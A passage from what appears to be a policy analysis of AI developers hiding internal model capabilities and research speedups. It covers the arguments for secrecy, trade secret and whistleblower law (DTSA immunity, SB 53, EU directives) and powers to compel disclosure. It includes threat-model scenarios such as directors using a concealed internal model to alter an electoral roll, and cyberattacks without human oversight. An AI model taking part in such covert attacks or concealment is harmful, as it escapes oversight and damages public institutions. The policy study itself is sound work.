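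They want to reform institutions and build resilience, meaning that society can withstand AI's dangers even if a model is misused or misbehaves. They call resilience the most neglected defence. They also want evidence about how fast AI is improving, including from regular open-ended tests that could give early warning.

Their bottlenecks are real, but they protect people only against uses of AI that need someone's cooperation. A company can't run a clinical trial without patients and regulators, but an attacker who wants to alter pension records doesn't need the pension office to reorganise itself. The chasm doesn't offer much protection here either. An attacker either gets into a network or doesn't, and AI has been improving fastest at tasks whose results are that easy to verify.

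AI research inside a developer also faces fewer of these obstacles than medicine does. The company may run short of chips or ideas, but it can let AI write the code, choose the experiments and run them overnight without having to persuade an outside institution, such as a hospital, to adopt AI.

Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and cite this as a reason to look beyond aligning models and restricting their spread. That expectation would not hold if a company concealed its lead. Banks and hospitals can prepare for attacks by models that their security staff can try out, but it is much harder to prepare for an ability that nobody outside one company has seen.

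If institutions are slow, they also need more notice. For a government that takes three years to redesign its job training, losing a year because a developer kept quiet about its model is a serious setback. The claim that capability is not power therefore makes the complaint about power less urgent, but it strengthens the complaint that legislators are making decisions in ignorance.

Kapoor and colleagues would be awkward allies for a secretive developer. All three also helped write *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (2026), which used a claim about Google's agents to press for independent evaluation.

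### The same law for every company

A law that singles out one industry is easy to abuse because legislators can aim it at companies they dislike. If the law binds every company, it also binds those they like, so they have a reason to keep it moderate. AI developers have some cause to worry about such abuse. A federal court found that the Trump administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, and a government that could demand the company's secrets would have another way to punish it. Defenders of the position would say that if concealed power is the problem, the legislature should write a duty that covers it in every industry.

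South Africa's Promotion of Access to Information Act, which Pozen cites in *Transparency's Ideological Drift* (2018), gives people access to any private body's records if they need them to exercise or protect a right. The law treats a soft-drink maker and an AI developer alike. But somebody has to request the record, so the law is of little use against a deep secret, which outsiders don't know to ask about.

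A law can also be worded generally and still apply to few companies. Under the Toxics Release Inventory, an American scheme that Pozen describes, factories above a certain size and level of emissions must file a standard form each year listing the toxic pollutants they release. The scheme doesn't name any company. A law on AI could similarly cover any organisation whose internal model passed a set of tests, whether it was a frontier developer, a bank or a defence contractor. Almost all soft-drink makers would fall outside such a law, so it wouldn't need to exempt them explicitly.

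What equal treatment requires also depends on which companies AI developers are compared with. Chemical manufacturers, drug companies and banks already tell regulators things that a soft-drink maker may keep secret, because what they handle is more dangerous. A developer whose internal model could break into government networks is asking to be treated like the soft-drink maker, although it has more in common with the chemical manufacturer.

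The fairness argument does support a useful requirement, which is that legislators should have to define the danger they are worried about in terms that cover any organisation posing it. Even then, they could choose a threshold that only one unpopular company meets, so courts would have to look at how the law works in practice as well as how it reads.

### Companies like to boast

Secrecy may seem an unlikely problem in the AI industry, which is better known for exaggeration, because powerful AI attracts the customers, investors and talented recruits that developers want. For example, no law required Anthropic to publish a history of how much code its engineers produce. It shows that the figure was flat until 2024, rose in 2025 when Claude began to run code itself, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. If companies would rather overstate their capabilities than hide them,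 a duty to disclose is unnecessary.

Patel thinks this incentive weakens as a developer's lead grows, because the developer has more to lose and less to gain from releasing its best model. He first argues that if progress doubles in pace, a two-month delay between finishing a model and releasing it will put a company as far ahead of the public as a four-month delay did before.

He also expects the delay to lengthen. To release a model, a company has to build safeguards against misuse, prepare secure versions for its cloud partners and deal with lawyers. It also has to train the model to do things that customers want but that don't help with AI research, such as designing slides. Engineers who do this work can't spend that time improving the next model. Releases might also become unpopular. If each new model threatened another group of office workers, the company might use the model only in-house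 to avoid a government reaction. Releasing models would bring in some extra revenue, but Patel thinks this is small compared with the reward for getting to superintelligence first.

This forecast is about releases, and companies can also boast about models they haven't released, as Anthropic did with the Riemann hypothesis. But fear of a government reaction applies to announcements too, and an announcement brings in less money if customers can't buy the model. The need for investors is the strongest remaining incentive to talk. It should last as long as developers need other people's money to pay for computing power, and a company with a decisive lead might not need that money for long.

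Companies also choose which abilities to advertise. In August, Anthropic had no commercial reason to tell the public what it told METR, that its speedup might have passed the threshold in its own safety policy. A legislature that relied on advertising would learn about the abilities that attract customers, and would have to guess how much of the advertising to believe.

### Disclosure rules that fail

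The sixth argument is that some secrets are harmful, but forcing companies to reveal them may not help. Much of the evidence comes from Pozen, who had earlier argued against deep secrecy. In *Transparency's Ideological Drift*, he describes how American reformers first wanted disclosure to help a strong government control big business. From the 1980s, governments increasingly used disclosure in place of other regulation.

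Disclosure laws often worked badly. A government task force reported in 2000 that written disclosures did little by themselves to help poor people borrowing to buy homes, because most could not understand the terms or look for a better loan. The forms also helped shield predatory lenders. In 2006 the Securities and Exchange Commission made companies publish more about executive pay, and, according to a study Pozen cites, pay went up. Laws that make companies report on human rights in their supply chains may give them good publicity at very little cost.

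Disclosure can undermine stricter rules. American courts struck down a series of limits on political spending while praising the rules that made spenders disclose it. An AI developer that published its research speedup every quarter might similarly tell legislators that the public was now fully informed and no further regulation was needed. People who want stricter control of developers have at least as much reason to worry about this as the developers' defenders do.

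*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) examined eighteen disclosure policies in the United States and elsewhere, and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was for. Successful policies have to be accurate, keep ahead of companies looking for loopholes and, above all, concentrate on what ordinary citizens need. The authors' Transparency Policy Project adds that disclosure works when readers routinely use the information to make choices and companies routinely change what they do in response.

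Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles met these conditions. *The Political Economy of Transparency* summarises early research which found that restaurants with high grades took in more money and those with a C took in less. Hygiene improved, and significantly fewer people went to hospital with foodborne illnesses. Diners see the grade at the door, when they are deciding where to eat, and can understand it without knowing anything about bacteria.

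A research speedup figure is much less useful to an ordinary citizen than a restaurant grade, because someone who reads that Anthropic's figure is 1.97 has no decision to make that evening that depends on it. But officials deciding how quickly to replace old ciphers, or legislators about to set a job training budget, could use the figure if it reached them in time and somebody explained what it meant. The research on failed disclosure therefore supports writing for readers who have a decision to make, but does not justify a company telling nobody.

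If the law required companies to report only whether a speedup had passed a factor of two, those close to the line would have a strong incentive to find a method of calculation that gave 1.97. They would have less to gain from a convenient answer if they had to report their best estimate, its range of uncertainty and how they calculated both. Companies would still try to influence the wording of the rule, and they would probably have some success because they care about it far more than most voters do.

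Pozen is more favourable to disclosure than its critics might expect. He thinks its returns diminish, so a little disclosure can greatly improve an extremely secretive process, while more disclosure about an open one may achieve nothing or do harm. By that reasoning, the first few facts about a hidden model would be worth more than another thousand pages about a public agency. He also thinks the case for disclosure is strongest where secrecy lets someone accumulate arbitrary power, and he includes multinational corporations among the likely places. He wants lawmakers to combine disclosure with substantive regulation, an approach he calls "transparency plus".

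The evidence that transparency policies fail may also be weaker than it looks. Michener (2019), in *Gauging the Impact of Transparency Policies*, argues that researchers often use tools that are bad at detecting gradual and indirect effects. That should make people slower to declare a policy useless, although it also makes success hard to prove. Pozen's later essay, *Seeing Transparency More Clearly*, argues that the effects of disclosure depend heavily on the setting. If so, nobody should infer much about AI from disclosure in mortgage forms or restaurants.

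### What the arguments can justify

The arguments differ in what they would let a developer hide, and from whom.

| Argument | Hiding methods | Hiding how capable a model is | Hiding its capability from officials too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy pays for research | Justified | Barely justified | Not justified |
| Disclosure helps rivals and hostile states | Justified | Sometimes justified | Only if officials can't keep it secret |
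| Capability is not power | Doesn't address it | Justified, if no decision depends on knowing | Justified, on the same condition |
| The same law for every company | Doesn't address it | Limits how legislators may write the duty | Limits how legislators may write the duty |
| Companies like to boast | Doesn't address it | Makes a duty unnecessary, if true | Makes a duty unnecessary, if true |
| Disclosure rules fail | Doesn't address it | Sometimes justified, from the general public | Not justified |

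The arguments about research costs and rivals best support keeping methods secret, and the doubts about disclosure rules mainly concern informing the general public. To justify telling nobody how capable its model is, a developer would also have to argue that capability is not power or that companies reveal their capabilities anyway, and both are claims about how AI is developing.

Much depends on whether advances in AI speed up further AI research. Forethought, a research organisation, argues that this feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns, citing evidence on how quickly research improves algorithms. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast doesn't prove this, since a single acceleration might level off. But Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the pace from rising further.

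Whether AI research speeds up or slows down bears on secrecy because it changes how important a lead over rivals is. Suppose that a developer's AI takes 12 months to become twice as good at research, and that each further doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. The fourth doubling then takes about five months (12 × 0.75³ ≈ 5.1), so a three-month lead grows from a quarter of a doubling to about three-fifths of one. If each doubling instead takes a third longer than the last, the fourth takes about 28 months, and the same lead shrinks to about a tenth of a doubling. In that case a developer's lead matters less over time, much as an ordinary technology company's does.

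The position also depends on how quickly competitors catch up, and on whether the best models reach the public within weeks or stay inside the company for a year. It depends too on whether a model can do serious damage without the cooperation of outside institutions, and on whether developers still need customers and investors. If progress levels off, rivals stay close and companies keep releasing their best models, there is little reason to ask more of AI developers than of other companies. Outsiders can observe some of this, such as prices and release dates, but only the developers have figures on the pace of internal research and the gap between internal and public models.

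## Trade secret law and its exceptions for the public interest and whistleblowers

Some employees of an AI developer can see how fast its research is going, which outsiders cannot. Trade secret law and the contracts those employees have signed largely determine whom they may tell. The law protects more information than people tend to expect, and most of its exceptions are for reporting illegal conduct, so they do little to help someone who wants to reveal a secret that involves no illegal conduct.

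### What counts as a trade secret

Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if it meets three conditions, which are set out in the Ninth Circuit's jury instruction *Trade Secret—Defined*. It must be secret, meaning that people who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. Its owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. It must also have actual or potential economic value because it is secret. The law applies even if an employee memorises the information instead of copying it.

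The European Union's Directive 2016/943 sets almost the same conditions. The information must not be generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to protect it. The UN's intellectual property agency, WIPO, points out that the directive gives the holder no exclusive right to the information. A rival that independently discovers the same information may therefore use it, as in the United States.

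A new training method easily qualifies as a trade secret under both laws if the developer guards it. Rivals would pay a lot for it, and the American definition lists methods, techniques and processes.

An internal model's benchmark score is probably valuable enough to qualify as a trade secret, as long as the developer has kept it to itself. Nobody could build the model from the score alone, but a rival that knew it could bring forward a launch, cut its prices or return to a line of research it had abandoned. If the developer puts the score in an advertisement, the score stops being a trade secret, though the method behind it may still be one.

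The size of a research speedup is the hardest of the three to classify. The figure has some competitive value, because rivals who see it learn that there is something worth looking for. But the American test concerns secrecy from people who could obtain economic value from the information, and a legislature makes no money from knowing the figure. A developer that hides it only because legislators might act on it therefore has a weak claim. In practice the developer would say that it was also worried about rivals, and a court might well agree. The rough doubling that METR reported is already public, so Anthropic can no longer claim it as a trade secret, although much of the evidence for it may still be one.

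Even if all three items qualify as trade secrets, the state can demand them. The European Union's directive leaves in place any rules that require companies, in the public interest, to disclose trade secrets to the public or the authorities. In the United States, the federal trade secrets chapter does not prohibit lawful government activity.

A confidentiality agreement can cover information that isn't a trade secret. An engineer may therefore break her contract by repeating a figure, even if she is sure it fails the legal test for a trade secret.

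### Bok on corporate secrecy

In *Secrets* (1982), the American philosopher Sissela Bok asks how far companies deserve trade secret protection. She thinks lying is usually wrong, but she does not think secrecy is wrong in itself, because people need some control over what others know about them to protect their plans and property.

Companies similarly argue that a firm may be unable to carry out plans it can't keep secret, and that it has less reason to pay for research that rivals can copy. Bok takes these reasons seriously but doubts that a large corporation can claim privacy in the way a person can. Companies have also used secrecy to hide hazards from workers and customers. Secrecy can damage the judgement of those who keep the secrets, because it shields them from criticism.

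Bok is most suspicious of secrecy when those keeping the secret have power over other people, and she would then expect them to justify it. On this view, a frontier AI developer with a large capability lead has more need to justify its secrecy than a soft-drink maker does, even if trade secret law treats them alike.

She is also cautious about whistleblowers. Because they accuse particular people and break with colleagues who expected loyalty, she wants them to check their facts and normally to try internal channels first. Checking the facts is sensible when the claim is about a research speedup, which even METR found hard to measure. Trying internal channels is less useful when the people in charge of them decided to understate the figure.

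### The American immunity

Until 2016, an American employee who gave a company's secrets to the government had to rely on a judge to excuse her on grounds of public policy. Judges weighed what the information was, how she had obtained it and why she had disclosed it. A post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog (2016) argued that this uncertainty deterred people from reporting crimes. A company could sue an employee for breaking her confidentiality agreement even if the government kept the information secret. She would probably need a lawyer before reporting anything, and most potential whistleblowers had never heard of the public policy exception.

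The legal scholar Peter Menell instead proposed a clear rule, a safe harbour for people who report illegal conduct. *Tailoring a Public Policy Exception to Trade Secret Protection* (Menell, 2017) explains that this helps the government enforce the law while still protecting trade secrets. An official who receives a secret in confidence doesn't pass it to competitors, so the company keeps its commercial advantage and loses only the ability to hide a crime, which trade secret law was never meant to protect. Menell also wanted confidentiality agreements to mention the safe harbour prominently, so that employees would know about it.

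Congress adopted the idea from an early draft of Menell's article and codified it at 18 U.S.C. 1833(b). The statute protects an individual from liability under federal and state trade secret law if she discloses a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". She may also include the secret in a court document filed under seal.

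Employers have to mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §1833*, an employer that doesn't cannot collect extra damages or legal fees from the employee. The rule also covers contractors and consultants, but it doesn't excuse anyone who breaks into files.

An older exception applied only if the agency receiving the report had authority over the violation. The amendment published by the Senate Judiciary Committee dropped that condition. This helps people who want to report something about AI, because it is often unclear which agency is responsible.

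The immunity protects people from trade secret claims, but it doesn't prohibit a company from firing them. It also doesn't explicitly cover claims for breach of contract, so a developer might still sue under the confidentiality agreement, and a court would have to decide whether such a suit defeats the purpose of the immunity.

### Misconduct and the public interest in Europe

Article 5 of the EU directive is broader. Courts must dismiss a trade secret claim if the defendant disclosed the secret to reveal "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" and acted to protect the general public interest. The article also has exceptions for freedom of expression, including media freedom, and for workers who disclose secrets to their representatives.

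Article 5 doesn't require the misconduct to be illegal or the defendant to report it to an official, so it may protect someone who tells a newspaper about conduct that was lawful but wrong. But "misconduct" is vague, and an employee who relies on the exception takes the risk that a judge will disagree with her about whether her employer's conduct qualifies.

The European Commission's first proposal paid little attention to whistleblowers. Abazi (2016) reports that the European Parliament pushed for stronger exceptions and obtained a new draft in December 2015. German business groups objected in BDI's *Trade secrets* (2016) that the protection for informants was "unduly strong".

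### What chemicals law refuses to keep secret

American chemicals law instead removes protection from one kind of information, no matter who reveals it. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the law behind DuPont's penalty over PFOA, companies can ask the Environmental Protection Agency to keep much of what they submit confidential, but generally not health and safety studies of chemicals on the market. The agency can still withhold the parts of a study that would reveal how a company makes a chemical or how much of it is in a mixture.

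An international agreement on intellectual property, quoted in Open Casebook's *Legal framework*, contains a similar idea. It requires governments to protect the test data that drug and farm-chemical companies submit for approval, "except where necessary to protect the public" or where governments have prevented unfair commercial use of the data.

The chemicals rule separates what a product does from how a company makes it, and AI law could make the same distinction. A company could then keep its training method secret, but not its tests of whether an internal model can break into government networks. An AI rule would also need to exempt dangerous details from disclosure, because a full report on a hacking test can show attackers what to do.

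### Who can report what under SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, was the first American state law with whistleblower protections specifically for frontier AI. It also requires developers to report on certain risks and forbids them to make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their own published safety frameworks.

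SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not stop them from telling the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a violation of the law. They may also report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law.

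Other employees rely mainly on section 1102.5 of the state's labour code, an older provision that protects anyone who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that this includes violations of SB 53 itself, so an ordinary engineer is protected if she reports a misleading safety statement. However, she cannot use SB 53's special protection to report a danger that involves no violation of law.

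If a covered employee sues for retaliation, she must show that her report probably contributed to what the company did to her. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. This helps her a great deal when only the company knows why it dismissed her. The threat of a lawsuit probably matters more than the fine for retaliating, which is at most $10,000. That is 0.002% of a year's revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that SB 53 counts as a large developer.

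Large developers must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously within the company, and must give those who do monthly updates on the company's response. The directors receive the reports every quarter. LawAI warns that a company may be able to work out who sent a report if few people can use the channel.

Late changes to the bill removed protection for contractors, whom developers often hire to test models, and cut the maximum penalty for other violations from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports criticism that the changes narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. "Illusion" is too strong, because the law shifts the burden of proof onto the company, but it is a fair warning to contractors who assume they are covered.

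### An engineer and an understated speedup

Suppose an engineer in California whose job is to make training code run faster sees an internal estimate that AI has made her company's research 2.6 times as fast. In its public report, the company says "less than twice as fast". Its published safety framework promises extra precautions once AI doubles the speed of its research, and the company is large enough for all of SB 53 to apply. She thinks the report is misleading, and her job gives her access to the file containing the estimate.

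The table shows what protection she would have in California, and what a colleague with the same information would have in the company's Dublin office.

| Whom she tells | US federal law | California law | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator | Immunity from trade secret claims, if she reports a suspected violation in confidence | The company may not retaliate if she has reasonable cause to suspect a violation | The company may not retaliate if she has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of EU law |
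| A legislator | Probably the same immunity, on the same conditions | Protection if she testifies to an official inquiry, otherwise doubtful | Uncertain, and courts may treat it as going public |
| A journalist | No immunity | No explicit protection | Protection in some circumstances |
| The public | No immunity | No explicit protection | Protection in some circumstances |

Her safest choice is to go to a regulator. She can tell the Attorney General that the report may mislead people about whether the company is following its own framework, which would violate SB 53. The federal immunity would protect her from a trade secret claim, and California's labour code would protect her job. Both laws would still protect her if she made a reasonable mistake. But the company could defend its report as an honest and reasonable reading of uncertain evidence, and METR's wide range of estimates for Anthropic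 shows how plausible that defence might sound.

She might suspect other violations. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI under state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards. If that theory succeeds, a misleading report could be illegal even when SB 53 doesn't cover it. If her company is selling shares, she could also go to the Securities and Exchange Commission, since federal law protects people who report securities fraud to it.

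Telling a legislator is riskier. A member of Congress is probably a "government official" under the federal immunity, but the immunity covers the engineer only if she is reporting a suspected violation, not if she just wants to help Congress write a better law. LawAI adds that a member of Congress may not count as a "federal authority" under SB 53. A slower route is to report to the state Attorney General, who may pass covered employees' reports to the legislature after considering the risk to trade secrets.

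Neither American law clearly protects her if she talks to a journalist or posts the figure online. The company could sue her, and in an extreme case prosecutors could charge her with stealing a trade secret. A second-order disclosure would be less risky. For example, she could say that the report leaves out an important estimate without revealing the estimate itself. This would give rivals little they could use, though her contract might still forbid it.

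The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in many areas. It also covers contractors, and relatives who might suffer retaliation. An employee can normally go public if she has reported to the authorities and they have not taken appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. She can go public immediately if she reasonably believes that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that the authorities would not deal with her report properly.

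The Whistleblower Directive counts conduct that defeats the purpose of EU rules as a breach, even if the conduct is not strictly unlawful, but the rules must be among those the directive covers. If they aren't, the colleague could still rely on Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive and argue that understating the speedup was misconduct. That might defeat a trade secret claim, but it wouldn't stop the company from dismissing her.

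### When concealment breaks no law

Suppose the company's framework doesn't mention research speedups and it publishes nothing about them. The company isn't raising money, no regulator has asked about its research, and no law requires it to report them. The engineer knows that AI has made the company's research 2.6 times as fast and that the directors are keeping this from legislators until their lead is secure.

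This is much worse for democracy than the first case, but her legal position is weaker. The company has made no false statement and she knows of no violation to report, so the federal immunity doesn't protect her, except perhaps when she asks a lawyer whether she has missed one. Section 1102.5 of California's labour code doesn't protect her either, because it depends on a suspected violation.

Becoming a covered employee might not help her, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk was never meant to cover a private company's power over a state. The law defines it as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. One kind is a cyberattack with "no meaningful human oversight". If directors used an internal model to alter the electoral roll, they would be directing the attack,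 and it might not kill anyone or destroy any property.

Some developers may be outside SB 53 altogether. It applies to companies that have trained a model, or started training one, with more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026, according to LawAI, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have done this, and only OpenAI was known to have enough revenue to count as a large developer. A company that uses computing power more efficiently could train a very capable model and stay below the threshold.

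An EU employee could still argue that hiding the speedup was misconduct. A judge might agree, particularly if the directors had written down why they were hiding it. But if the directors had just decided not to raise the subject, the judge might consider it an ordinary business secret.

The American exceptions work badly for a new kind of power because they protect employees who report what the legislature has already prohibited, and the legislature may need to hear from employees before it knows what to prohibit. A law requiring developers to report large speedups would also help employees, because hiding one would then be a violation they could safely report.

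### From OpenAI's exit agreements to a federal bill

In 2024, the main obstacle for departing OpenAI employees who wanted to criticize the company was a contract. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, had to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage OpenAI or give up nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). He refused to sign, and OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

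In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public (Burga 2024, *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*, Time). They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because many of the risks they feared came from conduct that was not yet illegal.

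Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, tries to solve that problem. It would cover warnings about a "substantial and specific" danger to national security or to public health or safety, even if no one had broken the law. Federal law has used this standard for government employees for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues say courts have not taken it to require a catastrophe. The bill would also stop companies from forcing whistleblowers into private arbitration.

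The engineer would have a stronger case under this bill if the hidden speedup came with a model that could breach government networks, which is plainly a matter of national security. Her case would be weaker if the speedup only meant that legislators were planning pensions and job training on false assumptions, because being badly informed is not obviously a "specific" danger. The complaint about power would therefore be stronger under the bill than the complaint about ignorance.

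In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, now extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. These protections were still proposals in August, when Sayidali and colleagues warned that the bills didn't deal with all the pressures that keep AI employees quiet.

Congress could weaken the existing protections before it adds new ones. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were also working on a draft in September that would override them. Such a law might displace SB 53's whistleblower rules, depending on its wording, but would be less likely to displace California's general labour code.

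The EU's AI Act extends the Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act from 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office had already opened a channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. Employees now have a much clearer right to use this channel, but only to report breaches, so the value of that right depends on what the Act requires developers to disclose about internal models.

### Speaking up in 2026

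The best-known disputes of 2026 mostly bypassed these legal channels. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the end of September. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a report that they had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. The researchers told NPR that the company had punished them for being outspoken about safety (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information and defended its decision in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

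In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to the press and say they stayed within their jobs as they understood them. Korbak was METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, when, they say, OpenAI was still working out its policies. Balesni was discussing limits on hard-to-monitor models with other companies, and says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang says she opened an executive's sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes.

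Outsiders can't tell who is right. Even if the researchers' account is accurate, the federal immunity probably would not have covered what they shared, because an outside evaluator is neither an official nor a lawyer, and working with one is not the same as reporting a crime. The researchers asked OpenAI for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Such rules would also help with assessing research speedups, because evaluators depend on employees who are willing to explain the data.

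Nolan (2026) concludes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Twenty House Democrats sent OpenAI's chief executive a letter asking him to protect whistleblowers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*), but the letter gives employees no new rights.

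Others went to the press after resigning. David Robinson, who had overseen the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's model releases, wrote in The Atlantic that the company rushed from one launch to the next without enough caution (王, 2026, *离职员工爆料OpenAI风险意识不足*, Xinhua news agency, China). Publishing an opinion like this is much safer than publishing an internal figure because it doesn't reveal a trade secret, but it also gives legislators less information.

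Outsiders have also tried to enforce SB 53. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by not publishing risk assessments it had promised (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). A watchdog can notice that a promised document is missing, but it needs somebody inside the company to tell it that a published number is too low.

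SB 53 exempts employees' reports from California's public records law, so employees may have used the confidential channels without the public hearing about it. Starting in 2027, the Attorney General must give the legislature an annual summary, with names removed, of the reports received from covered employees.

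## Legal powers to make an AI developer disclose its capabilities

Several laws can make an AI developer disclose a hidden research speedup, so a government doesn't have to wait for an engineer to report it. Some let officials demand information. Others give developers a standing duty to report certain things even if nobody asks. Only a standing duty reliably exposes a deep secret, since officials seldom ask about a capability they don't suspect.

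### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US president direct private industry for the sake of national defence. To help administer the Act, the president can also demand reports, inspect records and premises, take sworn testimony and require companies to keep records. This power to collect information applies whether or not a product is on sale, so it can cover internal models. The president could even use it to make a company start measuring a speedup it had never tracked.

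President Biden used this power in his October 2023 executive order on AI. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department about models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including how they secured the models and how the models performed in safety tests. The order covered training that was under way or only planned, so a developer couldn't avoid reporting by keeping a model in-house. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it never finalized it, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

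The revocation ended the reporting but left the power in place. A president could issue a similar order as long as Congress keeps renewing this part of the Act. Anyone who wilfully refuses to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison. Officials must keep information confidential if the company asks them to, unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence.

The scope of the power is less certain. A question about whether an internal model can break into military networks is obviously connected to defence, but a company asked whether AI will upset a thirty-year pension plan could argue in court that the president was using a defence law for general regulation. The answers would also go only to the executive branch, so legislators would learn of them only if the president chose to share them.

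### Congressional subpoenas

Congressional committees can demand documents and testimony on any subject Congress could pass a law about. In *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), the Supreme Court upheld this power because a legislature can't legislate wisely without knowing about the conditions it wants to change. This reasoning is very close to the complaint that corporate secrecy leaves lawmakers ignorant of AI capabilities. The Court later added, in *Watkins v. United States* (1957), that committees may not expose people's affairs for the sake of exposure, but a committee considering an AI bill could easily explain why it wanted to know how fast AI research was going.

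Internal models have no special protection from a congressional subpoena, and Congress doesn't accept that trade secrets give a company the right to refuse one. A committee can hear sensitive evidence in private, but it can also publish it, and the Constitution protects members from being sued for what they disclose in their legislative work. A developer therefore has less control over its secrets under a congressional subpoena than under almost any other disclosure power.

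The majority party in each house of Congress runs that house's committees and so largely decides who receives a subpoena. Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and take control in January 2027, while Republicans keep the executive branch. From then on, a developer on good terms with the administration could still face unfriendly questions from Congress.

Enforcing a congressional subpoena can be slow. Defying one is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. The Senate can also go to court itself, as it did against the chief executive of Backpage, a classified adverts website. In October 2015 a subcommittee demanded documents on how the site screened adverts for sex trafficking. The Senate voted 96 to 0 to sue in March 2016, and a judge ordered the chief executive to comply that August. If an AI developer were improving its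 models at twice the old pace, it could make what used to be 20 months of progress during a ten-month delay like this.

### Special reports to the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection and competition law. Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, it can order companies to answer written questions about their business, conduct and management, even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it questioned Anthropic, OpenAI and three of their large investors about their partnerships, and in September 2025 it questioned seven companies about chatbots that act as companions. The power is broad enough to cover internal models, though neither inquiry was about hidden capabilities.

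The commission can publish what it learns, except for trade secrets and confidential commercial information, which it can still give to congressional committees. Its staff published a report on the AI partnerships a year after sending the questions.

A company that ignores the order is liable for a fine of less than $1,000 a day, beginning 30 days after a formal notice. A year of fines would total less than $365,000, a trivial amount for a frontier developer. The commission can exert much more pressure by getting a court order, because a judge can impose much heavier penalties on a company that disobeys one.

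### Securities law

Securities law imposes an ongoing duty to disclose, but for the benefit of investors. Anthropic came under this duty when it went public in 2026. Listed companies must file public quarterly and annual reports covering certain material facts, meaning facts that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. An internal model or a research speedup can be material even if customers have never heard of it.

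The duty has already produced information. Besides telling investors how close it was to its own speedup threshold, Anthropic warned in its leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Companies have good reason to be frank in a prospectus because investors who lose money can sue over omissions.

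In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can't use the main securities anti-fraud rule to sue a company for saying nothing at all on a subject, though they can sue over a half-truth. A company that reports a modest speedup and leaves out a larger one is therefore more exposed to investor lawsuits than one that never mentions speedups. The Securities and Exchange Commission can still act if the company had to report the missing fact, and one of its rules requires companies to discuss known trends that are reasonably likely to affect their revenue. Deliberate fraud can bring large fines and up to 20 years in prison.

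Investors and citizens also want to know different things. A cheaper way to train models might be material to investors because it raises profits, while an internal model's ability to persuade people politically might not be if the company had no plans to sell the model. And the reporting duty doesn't apply to every frontier developer. Private companies that sell shares are subject to anti-fraud law but don't have to file public quarterly reports, and Basu reports that OpenAI has delayed its own share offering.

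### California's SB 53

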